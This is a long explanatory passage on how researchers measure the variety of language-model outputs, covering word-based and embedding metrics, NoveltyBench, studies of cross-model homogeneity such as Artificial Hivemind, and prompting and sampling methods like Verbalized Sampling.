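To work out how much variety a training stage removes, researchers need to measure how different a model's answers are, and the result depends on whether they compare words or meanings. Suppose someone asks "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The replies "Not much" and "Very little, it was uneventful" give the same information but have no words in common, so a measure that compares words would rate them as more varied than "You missed nothing" and "You missed everything", which share two of their three words but mean opposite things. A measure that compares meanings would rank the two pairs the other way around.

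### Shared words

The simplest measure, distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams (runs of n words) in a set of answers, divided by the total number of n-grams. For single words, the first pair has seven different words out of seven, a score of 1, and the second has four out of six, or 0.67. ROUGE-L measures similarity by the longest series of words that appears in both answers in the same order. The first pair has no words in common, so its similarity is 0. The second shares "you missed", two words out of three, so its similarity is 0.67. By both measures, the first pair is more varied than the second, even though the first two replies agree and the second two contradict each other.

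The question and the first two replies come from *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020). Tevet and Berant tested this weakness by asking crowdworkers to write sets of replies with either varied or similar content, and with varied wording in both cases. Distinct-n failed to separate the two kinds of set. Models trained to judge sentence similarity did better, and human raters did much better than any automatic measure. Tevet and Berant also found that temperature and similar settings mostly changed the wording of a model's answers and had little effect on content. So when a study raises the temperature and reports more distinct n-grams, the answers may differ only in wording.

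Human ratings have problems too. In pilot tests, raters gave low diversity scores to varied sets of poor answers, so Tevet and Berant asked them to rate quality first and then ignore it when rating diversity. Raters also struggled with sets of more than ten answers.

### Distance between embeddings

Embeddings can be used to compare answers without relying on shared words. The usual score, as for the Tülu 3 poems earlier, is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of answers. If three jokes have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.5, so the diversity score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

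*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a way to turn the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, using an idea from ecology. For $n$ answers, researchers put the similarities into an $n \times n$ table, divide every entry by $n$ and compute the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

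*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the score ranges from 1, when all answers are identical, to $n$, when all $n$ answers are completely dissimilar. For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. A similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 1.75, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1.22. The score also depends on how evenly the model spreads its output across different answers. If a model tells two unrelated jokes five times each, it scores 2.0, but if it tells one nine times and the other once, it scores 1.38.

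The result can depend heavily on the choice of embedding. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people and by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the Vendi scores were close, at 89.0 for the human essays and 83.8 for the models' essays, but with an embedding of style the human score was about twice as high, at 3.3 against 1.57. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) checked embedding similarity against human ratings of 90 pairs of answers. It had a correlation of 0.42 with rated similarity of meaning and only 0.14 with rated similarity of form, so even for meaning it is a rough guide to how people judge a single pair. In mathematics, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that neither n-grams nor embedding distance reliably detected whether two solutions took different approaches.

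These errors matter less when researchers average over many answers. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) scored novelty under 60 experimental conditions with an AI judge and with embeddings, and the two methods' averages had a correlation of 0.91. Agreement was weaker for individual outputs. Word-based scores were already close to their maximum for sets that the judge rated in the middle of its five-level scale, so they can't distinguish fairly varied sets from very varied ones.

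### Groups of equivalent answers

A third approach sorts answers that amount to the same thing into groups, called equivalence classes, and counts the groups. "Not much" and "Very little, it was uneventful" would go in one group, while "You missed nothing" and "You missed everything" would go in separate groups. A plain count ignores how evenly the answers are spread across groups, so two jokes told five times each score the same as one told nine times and another told once. Semantic entropy corrects for this by using each group's share of the answers. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that the correlation between semantic entropy and other measures, including word-based ones, varied from task to task. The paper takes this as a sign that semantic entropy captures meaning where the others capture wording, but the disagreement alone can't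 show which measure is right.

A newer method, used in *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), has a language model read a set of answers in order and measures how surprising each one is given the earlier ones. Surprise drops if the answers repeat a pattern. The method needs neither groups nor embeddings, but its score depends on the model that reads the answers, so scores from studies that use different scoring models aren't comparable.

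### How NoveltyBench works

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark based on equivalence classes. It has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, which cover random choices (rolling an imaginary 20-sided die), factual questions with many right answers (naming an African capital), creative writing and matters of opinion. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers removed inappropriate prompts and limited the influence of a few very active users, whose requests leaned towards topics such as anime. They then used GPT-4o to select prompts that allow several different answers. GPT-4o's choices matched the researchers' on 85% of a sample of 100 prompts.

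Each model answers every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, without seeing its earlier answers. Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and used 1,000 of them to train DeBERTa, a small language model, to label pairs the same way.

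To sort ten answers, the software compares each new answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing class. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. If $c_i$ is the class of the $i$-th answer, the distinct count for $k$ answers is

$$\text{distinct}_k = |\{c_1, \dots, c_k\}|$$

A model could get a high count by writing ten different bad answers, so the benchmark has a second score, utility. It assumes a user who reads one answer at a time and asks for another with probability $p$, called patience, which the researchers set to 0.8. Later answers count for less because the user may never see them, and repeated answers count for nothing:

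$$\text{utility}_k = \sum_{i \in N} w_i\, u_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p^{\,i-1}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{\,k-1}}$$

Here $N$ is the set of draws that started a new class, and $w_i$ is the weight of draw $i$. A reward model rates the quality $u_i$ of each answer from 1 to 10. The denominator makes the weights of all $k$ draws add up to 1, so a model that gave ten different perfect answers would score 10.

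Suppose a model tells these ten coffee jokes, with quality scores made up for the example:

| Draw | Joke | New class? | Weight | Quality | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coffee that got mugged | Yes | 0.224 | 8 | 1.79 |
| 2 | The same joke, reworded | No | 0.179 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | Sad coffee is a "depresso" | Yes | 0.143 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 4–6 | The mugging again, three times | No | 0.280 in total | 8 | 0 |
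| 7 | How Moses makes coffee: "Hebrews it" | Yes | 0.059 | 9 | 0.53 |
| 8–10 | The mugging again, three times | No | 0.115 in total | 8 | 0 |

The distinct count is 3 and the utility is 3.32. The Moses joke is the best of the three but adds the least to the utility, because most users would have stopped before reaching it. If the three jokes had come first, in the same order, the utility would have been 4.34. A model that told one perfect joke ten times would have a utility of 2.24.

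### What NoveltyBench found

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested 20 models, which averaged 3.2 distinct answers out of ten. The table shows half of the models, with the largest model of each family first.

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
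| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

According to NoveltyBench's *Leaderboard*, state-of-the-art models give fewer than four distinct answers in ten, but its counts are exactly 1 higher than the paper's for every model. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench* reports a December 2025 re-run in which GPT-4o mini scored 2.62, close to the paper's 2.65 and far from the leaderboard's 3.65, so the paper's counts are probably the ones to use.

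Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones in the same family. But the 405-billion-parameter Llama was more varied than the 70-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4o was slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini. Some of the small models' variety was of little use. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest distinct count of all 20 models but a lower utility than GPT-4o. Bad answers can't fully explain the small models' variety, however, because Gemma 2 2B had the second-highest distinct count and the highest utility.

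To provide a human comparison, eight of the researchers each answered the 100 prompts they had written. Together they gave more varied answers than most of the models did, although they all worked or studied at one institution. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. But this compares eight people with one model asked repeatedly, and the paper points out that one person would probably name the same car every time. The result shows that a model's answers are less varied than a group's, which is the relevant comparison if millions of people ask the same model for advice.

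Counting different answers also doesn't show how widely they are spread. GPT-4o's five rolls for the die prompt in the paper were 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13, which is four different answers, but none is below 13. Ten different answers out of ten isn't the right target for every prompt either, since a fair 20-sided die would average only 8.0 different numbers in ten rolls.

### Models of 2026

No NoveltyBench score seems to be available for any frontier model released in 2026. All leaderboard entries date from March 2025. A table in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) includes Claude Opus 4.6 but gives no NoveltyBench score for it. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a distinct count of 3.09 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and 7.35 for a version of Llama 3.1 tuned to give varied answers. The finding of fewer than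 four distinct answers therefore describes models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones could be better or worse.

The most recent results for frontier models concern novelty. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to describe a creature from another planet, 30 times for each of six prompts. AI judges checked ten features, such as how the creature moves, and gave a point for each one that differed in kind from Earth animals, so a creature earned a point for rolling but not for having six legs. The small open model Ministral 3 14B scored highest, with 6.55 out of 10, followed by Grok 4.7 with 5.42. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5.14, GPT-6 Astra 4.36 and GPT-6 Luna 3.28. When the prompt asked for a creature as different from Earth life as possible, every model scored at least 8.68, so even the low scorers could describe unfamiliar creatures when told to.

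On the plainest prompt, even the lowest-scoring model scored above the 1.93 average of 100 crowdworkers. The comparison favours the models, since any feature a description leaves out scores zero and people paid by the task tend to write less. The score also doesn't measure repetition, so a model could get 10 by describing the same creature every time. Somewhat similarly, one model in Parikh's one-word census named gouda, an unusual answer among models, as its cheese in all eight runs.

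Ten draws also give little evidence of what a model could produce, though a small sample is still the better guide to what an ordinary user will see. An answer with a probability of 1% has only about a 10% chance of appearing in ten draws, but is almost certain to appear in 1,000. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) collected about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models. Poems in common forms and on common topics were often repetitive, but the models could also write novel ones, and for especially rare or unusual prompts the variety of their poems approached that of poems by people.

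### Does variety fall as models grow?

Two broader creativity benchmarks produce different results, partly because they measure different things. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests creativity with 1,859 programming problems. Some require combining ideas from different fields, and others forbid the usual solution. The creativity score is quality times novelty, averaged over problems. Quality is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Novelty is the program's distance from a baseline solution, measured by combining embedding distance with the share of four-character sequences the two programs don't have in common. In a sample that experts also ranked, the benchmark's ranking and the experts' ranking had a correlation of 0.78.

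Across the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models solved more problems while novelty fell or levelled off. The paper calls this "convergence-by-scaling". Average novelty includes failed programs, and the 7-billion-parameter model failed more than 90% of the problems, so part of the fall could come from larger models writing fewer failed programs. The test also compares each program with a baseline solution, so it doesn't measure whether a model's repeated attempts resemble one another.

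In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no such general decline. They gave 17 models separate scores for quality, novelty and diversity on eight tasks in creative writing, divergent thinking and logical reasoning. Qwen2.5's diversity score rose from 0.445 at 7 billion parameters to 0.632 at 72 billion, but OLMo 2's fell from 0.640 at 7 billion to 0.586 at 13 billion. Most frontier models scored above 0.7, higher than any of the smaller open models.

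The conflict with NoveltyBench is smaller than it looks, because one of the diversity tasks in *CreativityPrism* measures variety within a single answer. It asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible, and a capable model can do this well but give the same ten nouns every time. Novelty scores were even less consistent, and some pairs of them were negatively correlated across models. Hou and colleagues explain that each task compares answers with something different, such as existing web text, known solutions to a problem or common uses of an object. A single creativity score therefore can't replace a test that repeats the same prompt.

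### Errors, padding and circularity

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested their equivalence classifier on only 100 pairs. The paper's main text reports 79% agreement with human labels, but its appendix reports 71%. Errors of this size could badly distort the distinct count. If each comparison had an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong, a model that gave one answer ten times would score about 2.0 on average, and one that gave ten different answers would score only about 5.5. Some models scored below 2.0 and others above 5.5, so the errors must be rarer in easy cases, such as near-identical answers. Errors on partly similar answers could still make it harder to tell models apart.

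Trivial differences can also inflate a score. Synonyms are enough to raise distinct-n. The equivalence classifier's score is harder to inflate, but a model could recommend the same car every time with a different runner-up, which a user might count as a new answer or as padding. Inspect Evals lets researchers raise the classifier's cut-off so that answers must differ more to count as distinct, though this would also merge some answers that really are different. In *AlienBench*, length alone can raise a score. Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had similar overall scores, 5.42 and 4.97, but Grok earned 0.60 points per 100 tokens and DeepSeek only 0.09.

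The utility score is partly circular because its quality ratings come from a Skywork reward model, which the researchers calibrated using scores from GPT-4. If that reward model gives typical text higher ratings, as typicality bias predicts, the benchmark would undervalue the unusual answers it is meant to encourage. In the coffee example, lowering the Moses joke's rating from 9 to 6 would reduce the utility from 3.32 to 3.15 and leave the distinct count at 3.

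Changing the reward model can move the utility score more than switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o does. Inspect Evals used a smaller Skywork model and obtained a utility of 3.55 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 3.11 in the original paper, although the distinct counts almost matched. The gap of 0.44 is nearly three times the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in the paper. Utility scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same reward model, and even then a bias in that model could affect the ranking. To check for such a bias, researchers could have people rate a sample of the answers and see whether the reward model gives less typical answers lower scores than people do.

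## How similar are the answers of different models?

A user who keeps getting the same coffee joke from one assistant can ask another, but this helps only if the second tells different jokes. Jiang and colleagues tested whether different models give different answers in *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best paper award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The title refers to their findings that single models repeat themselves and that models from different developers give similar answers.

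### Questions from real users

The paper's dataset, Infinity-Chat, draws on WildChat, the collection of real conversations that also supplied most of NoveltyBench's prompts. Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 short, non-toxic English requests to GPT-4. They used GPT-4o to remove greetings and meaningless requests, reword unclear ones, and classify each request as having one right answer or several good ones. This left 26,070 open-ended requests, such as one for a joke about electric vehicles, and 8,817 closed ones.

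As a check, three people judged each of 100 requests from the open-ended set. For 89% of the requests, a majority agreed that the request was open-ended. They were less sure how open the requests were. In 35% of judgements, people thought more than 20 different answers would be reasonable, and in 19%, fewer than three.

The researchers sorted about 100 requests by hand to create six broad categories and 17 finer ones, then had GPT-4o label the rest. A request can have several labels. Creative writing covers 58.0% of requests, explanations of concepts 23.6%, help with learning a skill 23.5%, hypothetical scenarios 22.2% and brainstorming 15.2%. These shares are approximate, since human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels only 74.7% of the time.

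Infinity-Chat also includes the 31,250 human ratings and comparisons that Jiang and colleagues used to test reward models and AI judges. These ratings and comparisons cover 50 of the requests, with 15 rated answers and ten compared pairs for each.

### Similarity within and between models

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models on 100 of the requests and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1, with a common setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The researchers measured the similarity between the answers' embeddings, which is 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

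When a model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. But the amount of repetition varies widely between models. In *The Alignment Tax*, all ten answers from Qwen3-14B fell into a single group on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for Mistral 7B.

The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.82 with Qwen-Max, a model from another Chinese developer, and 0.81 with GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two versions of Qwen produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because they share a developer.

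A baseline of 0.1 to 0.2 makes all these figures look extreme. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so their embeddings will be fairly close even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore built a stricter baseline from the answers of 43 of the original models. They compared pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8.

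This test still shows repetition within one model. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of same-model pairs in the original study had a similarity above 0.8. The evidence for similarity between models is weaker, because their averages range from 0.71 to 0.82 and different ideas already score about 0.71. Two models with an average of 0.71 could therefore be giving mostly different ideas, though an average of 0.82 is hard to reach unless they often give the same one.

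Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. The models' answers therefore overlap, but the models are far from interchangeable.

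### Time is a river

In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the embeddings of 50 answers from each model in two dimensions and saw two groups, a larger one centred on "time is a river" and a smaller one centred on "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the second group. A two-dimensional map discards most of the differences between embeddings, so they had Claude Fable 5 read answers from the 43 original models and list what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Weaving may have been more common among the 25 models on the map, which are not the same set as these 43. Among 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a river appeared in 80.5% of answers and a weaver in 13.6%.

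One dominant metaphor with a few rare ones is hardly better for users than two metaphors. If every model mentioned a river 90% of the time, a user who asked five different models would get a river from all five about 59% of the time. The topic of time is an extreme case, though. Of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, it produced the least variety within each model.

Most people might also compare time to a river, since the metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers to their requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers, but didn't use the answers because they suspected that most came from language models.

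### Comparisons with people

Two other studies used embeddings to compare models with people. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and seven models, each from a different developer. The tests ask for unusual uses of an object, a chain of associations from a starting word, and ten unrelated words. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used 390 prompts in 13 languages from the Open Assistant data, which include about three human answers to each prompt. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from 23 open models.

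| Task | Similarity between different models | Similarity between different people |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in 13 languages (Davey and colleagues) | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Uses for an object (Wenger and Kenett) | 0.541 | 0.262 |
| Chain of associations (Wenger and Kenett) | 0.466 | 0.165 |
| Ten unrelated words (Wenger and Kenett) | 0.335 | 0.181 |

The two studies used different embeddings, so only figures within a row are comparable. In every row, the models' answers were more alike than people's. In the object test, the models' average originality score was slightly higher than people's, so dull answers don't explain the similarity. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers, similarity fell to 0.292 for models and 0.150 for people, but the gap remained, so phrasing alone doesn't explain it either. In a further test with more objects, the answers of five Llama models were on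 average hardly more alike than those of the seven unrelated models, so choosing a different developer added almost no variety.

Davey and colleagues found a larger benefit from switching models. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.657 for answers from different people. Using different models closed just over half of the gap between one model and a group of people.

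Length might account for some of the remaining gap, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. When Davey and colleagues cut all answers to 500 characters, the same-model gap barely changed, but they report no such check for different models. Basque was an exception, with human answers more alike than those of different models. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in languages other than English, which made them look more varied than they were.

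Parikh counted one-word answers instead of using embeddings. When 105 models were asked to name a tree, 95% of their answers were "oak". When they were asked simply to pick a word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity". For comparison, Parikh took the first answer each person gave in surveys that asked US undergraduates to list members of a category. Only 31% of the students listed oak first. Across 14 categories, with one vote per model and one per person, the most common answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's.

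When models don't give the most common answer, they also tend to give the same alternative. Of the models' condiment answers other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. The models' answers varied more than the students' when the task was to name a country. The United States was the answer for 66% of the students, while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others.

The student surveys date from around 2004 and used a somewhat different task, so the exact gap is uncertain. But this result doesn't depend on an embedding or on the length of answers, and it agrees in direction with the other two studies.

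### Are newer models more alike?

Newer models still produce similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, close to the original result.

It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average similarity between models from different providers rose from about 0.50 to more than 0.60 on the object test, but only from about 0.66 to just under 0.68 on the Infinity-Chat requests. Each model answered each prompt once. The researchers also did not control for length, so longer lists of uses could explain some of the rise on the object test.

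After accounting for model size, Parikh found no clear overall trend in how conventional models' answers were. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers, while several of Anthropic's generation-5 Claude models gave less conventional ones.

### Why different models agree

Jiang and colleagues do not determine why the models give similar answers. The models may share pretraining text, may have been trained on one another's outputs, and may have learned from similar preference data or from raters with similar tastes. A study of finished models can't separate these explanations, because any of them could produce the similarity.

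Typicality bias could make models agree either by making each model's most likely answers even more likely, as in the sharpening formula, or by pulling all models towards answers that raters find familiar. Suppose two models tell the same four equally good coffee jokes. The first tells them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second ranks them by probability in either the same order or the reverse order. The table gives the chance that both models tell the same joke, with a sharpening exponent of 5. This exponent is larger than the measured bias would suggest for a 20-token joke at the usual DPO settings. In the last column, all raters prefer the jokes that the first model tells most often.

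| Second model's favourites | Before tuning | Tuning exaggerates each model's own favourites | Tuning follows the raters' shared taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 30% | 66% | 66% |
| The opposite | 20% | 1% | 50% |

Sharpening alone amplifies both the similarities and the differences between models, so it can't explain their agreement unless their most likely answers were already the same. A shared taste among raters could create agreement even between models whose answers initially differed widely.

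Some evidence suggests that models share favourites before post-training. When Fortier and colleagues made base models start like a helpful assistant, Llama usually called time a river and Olmo usually called it a thief. But both models, and a Qwen base model, most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. Shared training text seems a likely cause, though models don't simply repeat the most common word. Parikh found that the models' favourite answer had the highest word frequency of the answers they gave in only 14 of 96 categories. Recent pretraining text also contains a lot of chatbot output, so even agreement between base models may partly come from training on one another's output.

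Parikh also tracked how often three models gave the 105-model panel's favourite answer at each stage of training.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Similarity to other models' answers increased most during SFT, though part of the increase may just be the base models learning to answer the question. DPO raised similarity by 4 to 6 percentage points in the Olmo models and lowered it by 3 in Tülu. If raters' shared preferences were the main cause of the similarity, DPO should have had a larger effect, unless SFT examples written by other tuned models had already introduced those preferences.

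The word "serendipity" shows how hard it is to trace a single answer to its source. When asked to pick a word, the Olmo 3.1 32B base model never gave it in 199 replies. It was the most common answer after SFT, at 14%, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Preference tuning therefore weakened this favourite rather than creating it. The word appears in only 395 of about 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of these involve an artificial random-word tool, which returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. Machine-written training data may be the source, but Parikh found only a correlation.

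Later training can also move a model away from the others. DeepSeek V3.2 comes from the same base model as the earlier V3-0324 but had further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. In Parikh's census, V3.2's answers were on average about a third as common among other models as V3-0324's.

Researchers could test whether raters share a taste by tuning the two base models that use different metaphors for time, Llama (a river) and Olmo (a thief). They would tune both on the same human-written examples, then on preference pairs from separate groups of raters. If each model kept its original metaphor, tuning would only be exaggerating what the model had learned before. If both moved towards the same metaphor during preference tuning, the raters' shared taste would be the more likely cause.

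## Can prompting or sampling bring the variety back?

A user who keeps getting the same coffee joke can't retrain the model, but can change the prompt or how the software samples tokens. Changing the sampling does little if training has left almost no probability on the alternatives. Asking for several answers in one prompt works much better.

### Temperature and min-p sampling

A temperature of T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a tuned model starts a coffee joke with "Why" 99.9% of the time. One other good opening has a probability of 0.05%, and 5,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.05%. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability before rescaling. This raises the total probability of the nonsensical tokens far more than that of the good opening, because there are so many of them.

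Min-p sampling is meant to prevent this. It discards every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability. In the last column, that fraction is 0.02.

| First token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2, then min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why" | 99.9% | 38% | 98% |
| The other good opening | 0.05% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 5,000 nonsensical tokens together | 0.05% | 61% | 0% |

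The jokes are now coherent, but 98% of them still start with "Why". A min-p of 0.1 would also have discarded the other good opening.

Real gaps can be much wider. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. Across their tests, the gap between the two most likely answers ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 nats. At 14 nats, the first answer is about 1.2 million times as likely as the second. A temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI's interface allows, reduces that ratio to about 1,100. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17.

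Temperature also can't change which answer is the most likely. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small Qwen model to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. A higher temperature moves that figure towards 50% and a lower one moves it towards 100%, so no setting gets close to 0.5%. Even when the researchers used the right answer to pick the best temperature for each of 100 target distributions, they removed only 19% of the error.

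Zhang and colleagues found that poems by two open models became more varied when they raised min-p from 0 to 0.1. This is surprising because a higher min-p discards more tokens, which should reduce variety. They don't explain the result.

### How Verbalized Sampling works

Asking for a list produces some variety even from a model that always gives its most likely reply. Asked for one joke about coffee, such a model will tell the same joke every time, but asked for five, it will list five different jokes. Verbalized Sampling, the remedy Zhang and colleagues propose, adds a request for probabilities to the list prompt.

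The prompt asks for, say, five responses, each with an estimated probability between 0 and 1. The model returns them in a fixed format that software can split into texts and numbers. In the paper's coffee example, the model gives a pun on "a latte love" a probability of 0.18 and the other four jokes 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.07. The joke about the mugged coffee isn't among the five. To show the user one joke, software can draw one at random in proportion to these probabilities. They add up to 0.62, so it first divides each by 0.62, which gives the "latte love" joke a 29% chance. Software can also pick any of the five with equal chance or show the whole list.

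Users can also control variety by asking for responses whose stated probabilities are each below a threshold, such as 10%. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds generally made poems, stories and jokes more varied. On factual questions with many right answers, low thresholds produced more wrong answers, and below 1% the models often returned nothing. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that this control didn't work with Zephyr.

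There are two variants. VS-CoT has the model reason step by step before it writes the list. VS-Multi works over several turns, with the model writing one list and then adding alternatives while the first list is still in context.

### Most of the gain comes from the list

Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers to each of 100 prompts for poems, stories and jokes, with five answers per list. The table gives their diversity scores, measured by embedding distance and averaged across models.

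| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Reason first, then one answer | 12.2 | 23.2 | 39.9 |
| "Tell another", one answer per turn | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Plain list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| VS-CoT | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |
| VS-Multi | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |

A plain list without probabilities provides 66% of the gain from Verbalized Sampling on poems, 59% on stories and 89% on jokes. The effect of adding probabilities varies by model. For poems, they raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 19.4 to 28.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 22.2 to 28.2, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 scored slightly better with a plain list.

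These tests used a temperature of 0.7, which probably lowers the scores for direct requests a little. But Verbalized Sampling still balanced variety and quality better than direct or list prompts when the researchers varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 on poems. After DPO, Tülu 3 70B's score for direct poems had fallen to 10.8, but the same model scored about 30 with Verbalized Sampling, so training had not erased its alternatives.

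However, the score can be high even when every user gets the same list. If a model writes the same five jokes in all six calls, the 30 answers form 435 pairs, and 360 of those still consist of two different jokes.

People also rated the variety of pairs of answers, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Each task used a single model.

| Task and model | Direct | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
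|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, Qwen3 235B | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, human ratings and embedding scores both show that nearly all the gain in diversity comes from asking for a list. For stories, the two measures differ. With DeepSeek-R1, asking for a plain list raised the embedding score from 24.8 to 41.8, but people judging the plots saw almost no change. They did notice a difference with Verbalized Sampling, which also asks for probabilities. This is the best evidence that asking for probabilities helps, but it rests on 30 pairs per method, and only one person rated most of them.

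On questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state, asking for a list again produces most of the gain in variety. Across 40 such questions, with 100 responses to each, direct requests covered 10% of the right answers, plain lists 64% and Verbalized Sampling 67%. The researchers also had models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each method, then trained three small models on worked solutions to them. The small models averaged 32.8% on mathematics tests without this training, 30.6% after training on directly requested problems, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling.

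### What the proof shows

Zhang and colleagues also argue mathematically that probabilities should help. Their proof starts from the worst case, a model so collapsed that each prompt has only one possible output. A request for one joke then always gives the base model's most likely joke. A request for k different jokes always gives the same list, and picking from it at random gives each joke a probability of 1/k. If the list comes with probabilities, software can instead pick answer $y_i$ with its stated probability $p_i$. Now suppose the list contains every possible answer and each $p_i$ equals the base model's own probability. Then

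$$P(Y = y_i) = p_i = \pi_{\text{base}}(y_i \mid x)$$

and the base model's variety has returned in full. If each stated probability is wrong by at most ε, each resulting probability is also wrong by at most ε.

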